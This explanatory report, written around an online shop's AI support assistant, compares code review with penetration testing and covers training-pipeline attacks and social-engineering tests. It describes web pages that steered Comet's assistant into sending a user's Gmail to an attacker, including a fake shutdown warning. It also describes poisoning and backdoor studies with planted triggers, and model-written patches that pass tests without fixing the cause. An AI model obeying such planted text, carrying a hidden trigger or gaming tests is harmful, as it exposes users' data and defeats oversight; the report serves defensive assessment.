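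Finifter and Wagner also examined why the review missed 20 flaws. Eight were in the frameworks the teams had built on, which Finifter hadn't read. Another eight resembled flaws he had caught elsewhere in the same program, so he had apparently overlooked them. He may have lacked the knowledge to find the remaining four. A review that skips dependencies will miss the flaws in them, and an automated tool can help find flaws that a reviewer overlooks.

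The study probably overstates the gap between reviewing and testing, because it used an automated scanner instead of a human tester. A skilled person with several days would likely have found more. Finifter and Wagner also counted every flaw equally, whatever its severity. They advised using black-box testing alone on a small budget, and adding it to a manual review if the client can afford one, since the testing costs little by comparison.

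Scandariato and colleagues (2013), in *Static analysis versus penetration testing*, ran a controlled experiment in which nine participants looked for flaws in two open-source blogging applications. They found more flaws with static analysis than with penetration testing, and in less time. With so few participants, one unusually good or bad analyst could have affected the result.

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities*, Elder and colleagues applied four techniques to an open-source medical records system written in Java: static analysis, automated attacks, manual testing from a prepared list of test cases, and exploratory manual testing, in which testers follow their own ideas. Static analysis again found the most flaws, but those found by exploratory testing were more severe, so a client who compared only the totals would have dropped the wrong technique. *Applying Software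 Security Assessments in Realistic Contexts* (Elder, 2024) adds that using more techniques can improve results, though practitioners often consider a lower baseline sufficient.

None of these programs contained a language model, so the counts don't apply to the support assistant. The overlap between what scanners and reviewers find would probably still be small, because a scanner tests a site's responses while a reviewer reads its code, whether or not the site includes a model.

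### The Gradio and Comet audits

Trail of Bits has published accounts of two AI engagements with very different scopes. In one, it reviewed Gradio for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. The review took four weeks of effort in July 2024 and covered the server code and the sharing infrastructure. The auditors read code in three programming languages, and their tools included static analysers and Burp Suite (Trail of Bits, 2025). They reported 27 issues, eight of high severity, including one that could let several of Gradio's standard components leak arbitrary files from a user's machine. According to Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5*, the team fixed all the issues before release.

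The second engagement concerned Comet, Perplexity's browser with an AI assistant. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes adversarial tests of the AI browsing features in April 2025, before the browser's launch. The team first drew up a threat model with two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They worked out how the assistant's tools moved data between the zones, then wrote web pages to exploit those routes. The published account mentions no review of Comet's source code.

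All the exploits were designed to send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of a web page. In one, the page claimed to have an abuse prevention system and instructed the assistant to open an "abuse detection page" and copy its text for verification. That page redirected to Gmail, where the user was already logged in, so the assistant copied the user's emails and submitted them.

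Another exploit shows why reading code could not have replaced this work. The page contained a fake system warning that the assistant might be shut down for poor performance. The attack worked when the testers accidentally misspelled three words in the warning, but once they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised it as fraudulent and ignored it. Nobody could have predicted that from the browser's source code, because the behaviour came from the model's weights. A code reviewer could still have seen that the assistant could open Gmail and then send text to an unknown website, and could have recommended restricting that.

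Each scope suits its product. A library like Gradio runs on other people's machines with whatever model they choose, so its own code is most of what a reviewer can usefully check. Comet's new risk came from an assistant that acts inside a user's logged-in accounts. The support assistant has both kinds of risk, because it follows instructions in help articles and its refund function is ordinary code written by the shop's developers. A client who ordered only a test like Comet's could receive a thorough report on prompt injection and still have secrets in the repository.

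A careful code review can also miss flaws. In February 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry, described a flaw in Gradio's login feature. It affected every version from 4.16.0 until 6.6.0, including the audited version 5. Applications running outside Hugging Face's own hosting offered a mock login page, and any visitor who opened it received the server owner's Hugging Face access token in a cookie. Tenable's *Gradio* (2026), an advisory from another security firm, notes that a remote attacker could steal the token from any such application they could reach. The flaw affected only applications with a login component, which may help explain why it went unnoticed for so long.

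### AI code analysis and the backlog of fixes

AI models now do much of the reading that used to make reviews expensive. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Writing test programs has become faster too. Trail of Bits reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign for zlib, a compression library, in a day, whereas such work once took skilled researchers weeks.

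The largest public record of results comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Selected organisations use its Claude models to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them (6,376) and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those as real. The confirmed flaws include some that had already been reported and some that the projects' maintainers don't intend to fix.

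Flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the vulnerability researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Garrity also found that the ledger had gained 15 fixes since early September, while total findings rose by nearly 12,000.

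The figure of 217 probably understates the number of flaws repaired. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products.

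The backlog has grown even on Anthropic's more favourable count. The table compares that count with the dashboard's figures for May, which Openwall (2026) quoted at the time.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. The comparison is approximate because the November update removed many duplicates from the count of reported flaws, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

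Trail of Bits counts 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases under Patch the Planet, a similar effort involving OpenAI and Trail of Bits. The projects have accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23 per cent, and another 213 proposed fixes are waiting for a decision. That rate is higher than the other programme's 12 per cent, but the two programmes count differently, so the gap may not mean much.

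People have to check the findings, which takes time. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and in October it began offering projects a service that sends reports without this review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Poireault writes that 19 of those 34 were not vulnerabilities and that Stenberg had confirmed six, all of low severity.

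A client also cannot safely leave the repairs to a model. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. A patch counted as successful if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but did not fix the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but a developer still needs to read each patch before it goes live.

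The online shop is in a better position than the maintainer of a popular open-source project. It decides when to run a scan, its developers know the refund code, and it has no queue of reports from strangers. If an AI scan of the support assistant produced 30 candidates and a developer needed half an hour to check each one, the checking would take 15 hours, or about two working days, the same as the human review in the earlier timetable. But the shop's own developers could do this before the testers arrive, so it wouldn't reduce the testing time.

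AI analysis removes most of the cost argument for excluding source code. The remaining costs are for checking the findings and repairing the flaws, and the client would have to pay for repairs however it learned of the flaws. A client who expects to be short of developers can postpone the less serious repairs, which is better than not knowing about the flaws.

Many of the flaws that Anthropic has published are memory errors in software written in C, which the shop's Python refund function is unlikely to contain. The models have also found failures of access control, such as a complete authentication bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat. To find the missing refund limit, a model would need the prompt as well as the code, as would a human reviewer.

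The shop's dependencies may also have flaws that have been reported but not patched. Anthropic's ledger doesn't name the affected project until a flaw's disclosure period ends, so the shop can't look up whether it uses one of these libraries. A tool that compares the dependency list with databases of known flaws won't detect the problem either. The shop's best protection is to install updates quickly and limit what each library can reach.

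### Penetration tests with access to the code

Clients can choose a grey-box or white-box test as a middle option between a full review and a test from outside. The testers can look at the code when it helps them but needn't read all of it. A tester who sees that the refund function contains no limit could call it directly on the staging copy with a large amount, and a single attempt would prove that the code doesn't enforce the rule.

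Access to source code makes a tester's report more useful to developers. A static analysis tool typically points to the line where harm could occur, while a tester describes the input that caused it. Testers with code access can provide both, so developers can reproduce the attack and know which line to change. Testers can also quickly discard a suspected flaw if they see that another part of the program blocks it.

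This kind of access takes little testing time, so it suits even a four-day test. But coverage is uneven, because testers open the files that their attacks lead them to and may never look at how the shop stores passwords or loads its model. A client who later reads that the testers "had access to the source code" could easily assume that they reviewed it. The contract should require the report to name the commit and list the parts of the code that the testers read.

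The code also has to match the system under test. If the shop hands over the current code while the staging copy runs last month's version, the testers may waste hours on a nonexistent flaw or dismiss a real one. They can compare version numbers on the first morning. The prompts need the same check, since an engineer can often change them without releasing new code.

Some clients object that giving testers the source code is unrealistic because a real attacker wouldn't have it. The objection is partly valid when the client wants to know how far an outsider would get in a week. It is weaker when the client wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, because testers have less time than attackers and access to the code partly makes up for that. Some attackers could also know the code, such as a former developer who remembers it well or an intruder who downloads it through a stolen employee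 account.

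## Security of the training pipeline

An attacker can make the support assistant harmful even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with the script that fine-tunes it. The attacker could edit the tickets the script reads, break into the computers it runs on, or replace the weights it saves. Penetration tests usually don't cover the script, the tickets, the computers or the saved weights.

### What an attacker could change or steal at each stage

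The shop's pipeline begins with data collection. A program exports the week's tickets, which any customer can write. A developer who trains a model from scratch is more exposed, because much of the training text comes from the public web. Reviewers list every source and who can write to it. They also check whether the shop would notice a few accounts filing hundreds of similar tickets.

In the next stage, labelling, support staff mark the replies that the model should learn to imitate. Someone who controlled an employee's account could mark replies that grant unjustified refunds as good. Reviewers check that the system records who approved each reply and that a second person looks at a sample.

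The labelled tickets then go into storage, where an intruder could copy customers' details or edit tickets that staff have approved. Reviewers check who can read and write the files. They also check whether the shop records a hash of the approved data (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) and whether the training job compares the data against that hash before it starts.

The training computers run the fine-tuning code and many outside libraries. An intruder there can change the code or the data, or steal passwords and expensive computing time. Reviewers find out which networks can reach the machines, who may start a job, and where the libraries come from.

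The job saves the model's weights several times during training so that engineers can resume after a crash. A thief who copies the weights gets the shop's model and any customer details it has memorised. Reviewers look for forgotten copies as well as the final file, and read the download logs. A leading AI developer would protect its weights much more strictly than a shop needs to.

The finished weights go into a model registry, a catalogue of versions in which a label marks the one the live servers should load. An attacker who can move that label can serve customers an old or altered model, so reviewers check who has permission to move it. At release, a script copies the chosen weights to the servers, and an attacker who controls the script could substitute others. To detect any swap since approval, reviewers can compare the hash of the weights on a live server with that of the approved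 version.

### Attacks on training clusters and AI libraries

Attackers have already broken into many machines running Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work, including training, across many computers. By default, anyone who can reach Ray's interface for submitting jobs over the network can run commands on those machines without logging in. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the first known campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

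Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found thousands of compromised servers. Intruders had taken files of scrambled passwords and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The servers also exposed database passwords, keys to other machines, and Hugging Face tokens that would have let an intruder overwrite a victim's published models. Oligo Security warned that attackers could steal models or infect them during training, but its account does not show that anyone did. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, said at the time that it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget.

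Anyscale regards the open interface as a feature and disputes its listing as a flaw, because Ray's documentation tells users to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. Oligo Security points out that many tools that check dependencies for known flaws skip disputed entries. A company that relied on such a tool might therefore have received no warning, but a tester who tried to reach the interface from the internet could have found it quickly.

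The number of Ray servers reachable from the internet then grew. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, counted over 200,000, though some were decoys set up to attract attackers. In the newer campaign they describe, intruders used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster, and limited it to about 60 per cent of the processing power to avoid notice. Both researchers work for Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks.

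Ray now offers token-based login, but OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last updated in October 2026, still describes it as optional for customers on version 2.52.0 or later. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), a since-rejected entry in the US vulnerability database, notes that version 2.52.0 left the login off by default and that Anyscale planned to change this. A reviewer therefore has to check the setting as well as the version number.

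Training jobs also run third-party code. Ultralytics is an AI library with almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository of Python libraries. The first version downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. It stayed available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). A training job that installed the newest version during those hours would have run the attackers' code in the same environment as the training data and weights.

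PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first two compromised versions of Ultralytics to a cache of reusable files that the project's automated build used. The attackers tampered with the cache, so someone who read only the library's source code would have missed the addition. For the other two, they used an old access token that nobody had revoked. PyPI advises projects to specify the exact version of each library they use and verify its hash. A training job set up this way would have stayed on the last good version.

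### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker who can't break in may still be able to poison the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents that takes. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They trained three models for each configuration, 72 in all.

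Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents made models of every size write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise, while 100 documents were too few. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

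However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data survives later training on clean data. They trained three sizes of model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, and then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name and could occur on that company's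 machines without further action by the attacker. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at the same task produced the malicious command.

| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt succeeds less often than these figures suggest, but an attacker can make many attempts on an agent in daily use. The amount of poison was also large. At 0.1 per cent, it was 100 million tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. But the largest model still produced the command on some tasks when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens.

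Larger models are not more vulnerable to every kind of poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a different attack, in which text planted in public discussions makes a model favour one named thing over another. After instruction training, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15 per cent. One possible explanation is that clean training can correct a general bias because it affects ordinary answers, but does not remove a backdoor because clean examples never contain its trigger.

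The evidence closest to the shop's case concerns fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. Reviewers also can't treat a fixed number of poisoned tickets as a safe limit. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an attack with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

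### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

A reviewer might test a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone, then approve the data if nothing bad happens. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this check can fail. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 answers they kept contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on those answers never replied in German.

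The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

Models that start from the same weights can pass on traits through apparently unrelated data, but the effect of clean data doesn't depend on this. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 requests from Michael answered with obsolete bird names. Adding 20,000 requests from other people, answered with current names, raised the share of replies to Michael in a 19th-century style from 8.1 to 71.9 per cent. A third experiment used examples of cheating on tasks, paired with a prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt,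 the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when the researchers mixed in clean examples.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. Training mostly ties German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, so the name becomes the better explanation. Their simplified model gives the share *L* of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger:

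*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qK*))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples and *K* the number of clean ones. The value *q*, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* express how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3 per cent without clean data. It rises to 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples but stays at 3 per cent if the added data is unrelated. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the good fit with the measured 0 and 72 per cent only weakly supports the explanation.

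The experiments used two small language models, an image classifier and poisoned data that the researchers built themselves. Most of the language-model runs trained a small add-on instead of all the weights. With about 50,000 poisoned examples, the smaller language model learned the backdoor without any clean data. With a different training algorithm, it never learned the backdoor. The result still suggests a risk for the shop, because its ordinary tickets closely resemble any poisoned ones and could supply the contrast that helps a model learn the backdoor. A reviewer who wants to know what a suspicious batch does has to train a model on the full mixture of data.

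### Why tests of the finished model cannot rule out tampering

The calculation for the refund limit also applies to hidden triggers. If a trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of test inputs, the probability that *n* independent inputs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it occurs in one input in a million and the testers try 10,000, they have about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. They would need around 3 million inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once.

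Even that figure assumes that someone knows how rare the trigger is, and the attacker decides that. Ten random letters and digits can form about 3.7 quadrillion different strings, and a tester who tried a million every second would need 116 years to try them all. Randomly sampling ordinary questions gives no assurance against such a trigger, however many the testers ask.

Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if it also responds to text that resembles the trigger. In the cheating experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a prompt similar to the trigger produced misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the untrained model. But the fine-tuned models that Souly and colleagues tested mostly ignored phrases similar to the trigger. Measuring a model's general ability doesn't help testers find a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models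 scored 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3 per cent.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that some backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, are undetectable. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

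"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that is infeasible to detect by querying it. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can forge without a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that queries both the original and the altered classifier can find even one input on which they differ. An algorithm is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A bank that bought such a classifier could run as many of these tests as it could afford and still not find the backdoor.

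In a further result, the trainer hides the backdoor even from an examiner who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. The result covers only two simple kinds of model, those built on random Fourier features (randomly chosen wave functions of the input) and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. It also depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

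These proofs assume a malicious trainer, so they matter when a company buys a model but much less when a customer files poisoned tickets. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on poisoning. If an attacker can influence training only through the labels on the data, a successful attack shows that the trigger rule can be learned by training on labelled examples. A defender with the model and as many examples could recover the rule by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. But the defender first needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, so the result is more useful for investigating a known attack than for discovering an unknown one.

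*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, and that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors with the weights can study the model's internal signals and search for failures far more efficiently, and those with the training data and code can look for poisoned data and trace a fault to its source. To reduce the risk of leaks, the developer can let auditors run their tools on its own servers, host them on site, or bind them by contract.

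*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, noting that it shows how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is a good argument for including black-box tests in every audit, but it doesn't make them sufficient for finding a backdoor, because a backdoor's designer intends the system to behave normally when tested.

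### Practical reasons for leaving the pipeline out

Clients still have reasons to exclude poisoning tests from an ordinary engagement. If a test on the live pipeline damages the shop's model, training on the next week's clean tickets may not repair it, so the shop would have to restore the previous weights, delete the planted tickets and train again.

Repeating a weekly fine-tuning run has a modest cost, but a developer who trains a large model from scratch could have to repeat the most expensive part of the work. That developer can instead run poisoning tests on smaller models, as the researchers above did, though the results may not carry over to the full-sized one.

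The shop can't inspect the training pipeline behind its open-weight model, including how the developer collected text from the web, and it inherits any backdoor that remains in the weights. It can ask the developer for records of the training data and of any checks for poisoning, and it can examine the published weights itself.

### Three engagements and what each one misses

A penetration test of the training infrastructure covers storage, training computers, the registry and the build system. The testers might start with a data engineer's account, as if an attacker had already taken it over (an "assumed breach"). They would then try to edit an approved ticket, start a training job, copy a dummy file stored beside the weights, and move the registry's label to another model. Such a test would probably find an open Ray interface or a forgotten token. It would miss a customer who submits poisoned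 tickets through the normal form, because that customer doesn't need to break into any system.

A review of data and software origins starts from the released model and works backwards. Reviewers identify the weights file, the job that produced it, and the code version, libraries and data that the job used, and ask for evidence at every step. NIST SP 800-218A (2024), which extends NIST's advice on secure software development to generative AI, recommends recording where training data came from and analysing it for signs of poisoning and tampering.

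Signing the model helps secure the later stages of the pipeline. The training system signs the hash of the weights with a secret key, and the live servers refuse any file whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who swaps the file in the registry would then also need the key.

The Ultralytics attack shows the limits of such records. PyPI could tell from signed statements of origin that the project's own build system had published the first two malicious versions, and the lack of statements for the other two helped reveal the stolen token. But the statements for the first two were genuine, because the attackers had corrupted the build before it published anything. The shop could likewise put a valid signature on a model trained on poisoned tickets. Reading the data might not reveal the problem either, since the number lists from which a model learned to speak German contained no German.

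Specialists can also examine the finished model's weights for backdoors. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5 per cent of the time.

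The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of another method on a model that repeated a hostile sentence whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed", which is close to the trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator could use such suggestions as a starting point, but an automated check that looked only for the behaviour itself would report nothing.

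For the support assistant, the most worrying backdoor would be a hidden instruction to call the refund tool. *SilentCall* (2026) studies tool calls triggered by an ordinary-looking cue in the model's context, and notes that defenders can't remove the cue by cleaning the inputs unless they know what it is. If a backdoor goes undetected, a limit in the refund function would still cap the loss. Examining the weights can't show whether someone has stolen a copy.

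### Customers' tickets and help articles

An attacker could try to poison the weekly fine-tuning by buying cheap goods and filing believable complaints that all contain the same odd phrase. Staff would approve the refunds and mark the replies as good examples. The model might then learn to associate the phrase with refunds, especially since thousands of ordinary tickets lack the phrase and many of them end without a refund.

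This attack is plausible enough to test but not known to work, and none of the experiments above tried it. The researchers put their poisoned examples straight into the training data, whereas the shop's attacker would first have to get them past the staff. The attacker might also need a lot of them. Clarke and colleagues needed about 500 poisoned lists to teach Qwen3-8B its backdoor, and 500 complaints containing the same phrase would be expensive to file and fairly easy to notice.

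The table compares this route with poisoned help articles, which testers normally have permission to try.

| | Poisoned help article | Poisoned ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write it | Staff, or an intruder with an editor's account | Any customer |
| When it takes effect | When the search next retrieves the article | After the next fine-tuning run |
| How the shop can trace it | The log shows which article the model read | No log connects a reply to a particular ticket |
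| How the shop can undo it | Delete or correct the article | Restore earlier weights, remove the tickets and train again |
| Usual place in the scope | Included as part of retrieval | Excluded along with training |

The ticket is easier to submit and harder to trace or undo, yet the usual scope leaves it out. Even with this exclusion, testers may add to the training data by accident. If the weekly export includes conversations from the staging copy, the hostile messages that testers send to the chat page will become training examples. Before any test begins, the shop should mark the testers' accounts and confirm that the export skips them.

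The shop can test much of this route without training anything. Testers file harmless tickets containing a unique phrase, some from one account and some from many, and staff who don't know about the test handle them as usual. Before the fine-tuning job starts, the testers search its training file for the phrase, count their tickets, and delete them. If most of the tickets reached the file, an outsider can add text to the training data, and if none did, the filters worked against those tickets.

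To find out whether the model would learn from such tickets, the testers have to train a separate copy of it. They plant tickets that pair their trigger phrase with a harmless behaviour, such as ending the reply with a particular word, and mix them with a normal week's data. They also train a second copy without the planted tickets for comparison. Because they know the trigger, they need very few prompts to test for it. If the phrase worked 72 per cent of the time, as the name Michael did, all five of five prompts would fail only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A positive result would show that an attacker could plant a behaviour this way, but not whether one already has.

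The first of these tests fits into an ordinary contract. The shop lists the ticket export as a target and requires the testers to stop at the prepared training file. The second test needs a copy of the pipeline and someone who understands fine-tuning, so most shops would buy it separately.

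## Deceiving staff and entering premises

An attacker who can't break into the shop's training computers may be able to talk an engineer into giving up a password, or walk into the office and use an unlocked laptop. Ordinary penetration tests rarely include either. Pivot Point Security (2013), a firm that sells security tests, wrote in a post it updated in 2018 that fewer than 5 per cent of its penetration tests included physical security. The figure is old and comes from only one firm. The firm added that most physical tests involve deception too, because testers pose as employees or visitors, wear fake badges, or follow someone through a door.

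### How testers deceive staff

A social engineering test starts with a question the client wants answered. The shop might ask whether its support staff would give a caller another customer's address, or whether an engineer who can start the fine-tuning job would type a password into a false login page. The testers then propose a pretext, the false story they will tell, and someone with authority at the client approves or rejects it. Lawyers, the personnel department and staff representatives may also have a say. A story about redundancies or a sick relative might work well but would distress staff. *How to Integrate Social Engineering into an Information Security Assessment*, a guide on Lenny Zeltser's website, warns that testers can easily overstep, for example by pushing an employee too far on the phone or asking a question that is too personal.

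A recent trial shows how the rest of the procedure can work. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. The university's administration and staff committee had approved the training, and the researchers worked with its data protection office. They collected addresses from public staff directories, as an attacker would. A week before the first email, the university told employees about the exercise but not its exact dates. The researchers checked all the emails, removed four with inappropriate content, and sent the rest during working hours over two weeks. Anyone who clicked on a link reached a page that explained the exercise and how to recognise phishing. A week after the last email, all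 employees received a message saying that the exercise had ended and explaining its purpose.

Each link contained a random code, and the researchers analysed clicks only in aggregate. This protects individuals when thousands of people take part. If the shop tests the three engineers who run its fine-tuning, colleagues who read that one of them gave away a password can probably guess who it was. A random sample of all employees avoids that problem and gives a click rate for the whole company, but it may miss the few people whose passwords give access to the training pipeline.

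Security software can distort the count. It may block the false emails, or open their links to check them, which looks like a click. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes both problems in a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In each of two months, a filter caught nearly all the emails to one group, so the researchers discarded that group's results for that month. They also removed clicks that came from Microsoft's network. Testers usually set the filter to let their emails through, so a click rate measures what employees do once the filter has failed. A useful report also states how many people entered a password, how many reported the email, and when they did so.

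### How testers enter a building

Before a physical test, the parties agree on addresses, hours and methods. The shop would have to decide whether testers may pick locks or only follow people through doors, and whether they may open drawers or touch laptops. The testers might try to reach a network socket, find a password on a whiteboard, or copy a dummy file from an engineer's unlocked machine. If the shop rents its servers from a cloud host, testers can't physically reach them through its offices, but an engineer's laptop may still give access to the weights stored on them.

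The testers carry an authorisation letter that names them, the client, the sites, the dates and the permitted methods. It gives telephone numbers for people who know about the test and will answer at night. An intruder could forge such a letter, so a careful guard looks up the number in the company's own directory. If the guard can't reach anyone, the testers should stop and either leave or wait, as the guard prefers. After the test, they return badges, remove any planted devices and lock the doors again.

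Testers can take photographs or leave something behind to prove that they got in. During tests of Iowa's court buildings in 2019, testers left a business card on the desk of their contact at the client, and he emailed his congratulations the next morning. A state trooper had met them in that building during the night, checked their authorisation and let them carry on.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

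At another building in the same series of tests, the letter did not protect the testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire, which Iowa's Judicial Branch had hired. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the client authorised physical tests at five locations and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. At the Dallas County Courthouse, the two men found a door unlocked, closed it, and then got past it to document its weaknesses. An alarm went off, and they waited for someone to respond. Six deputies and officers verified who they were and told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and had them taken to jail.

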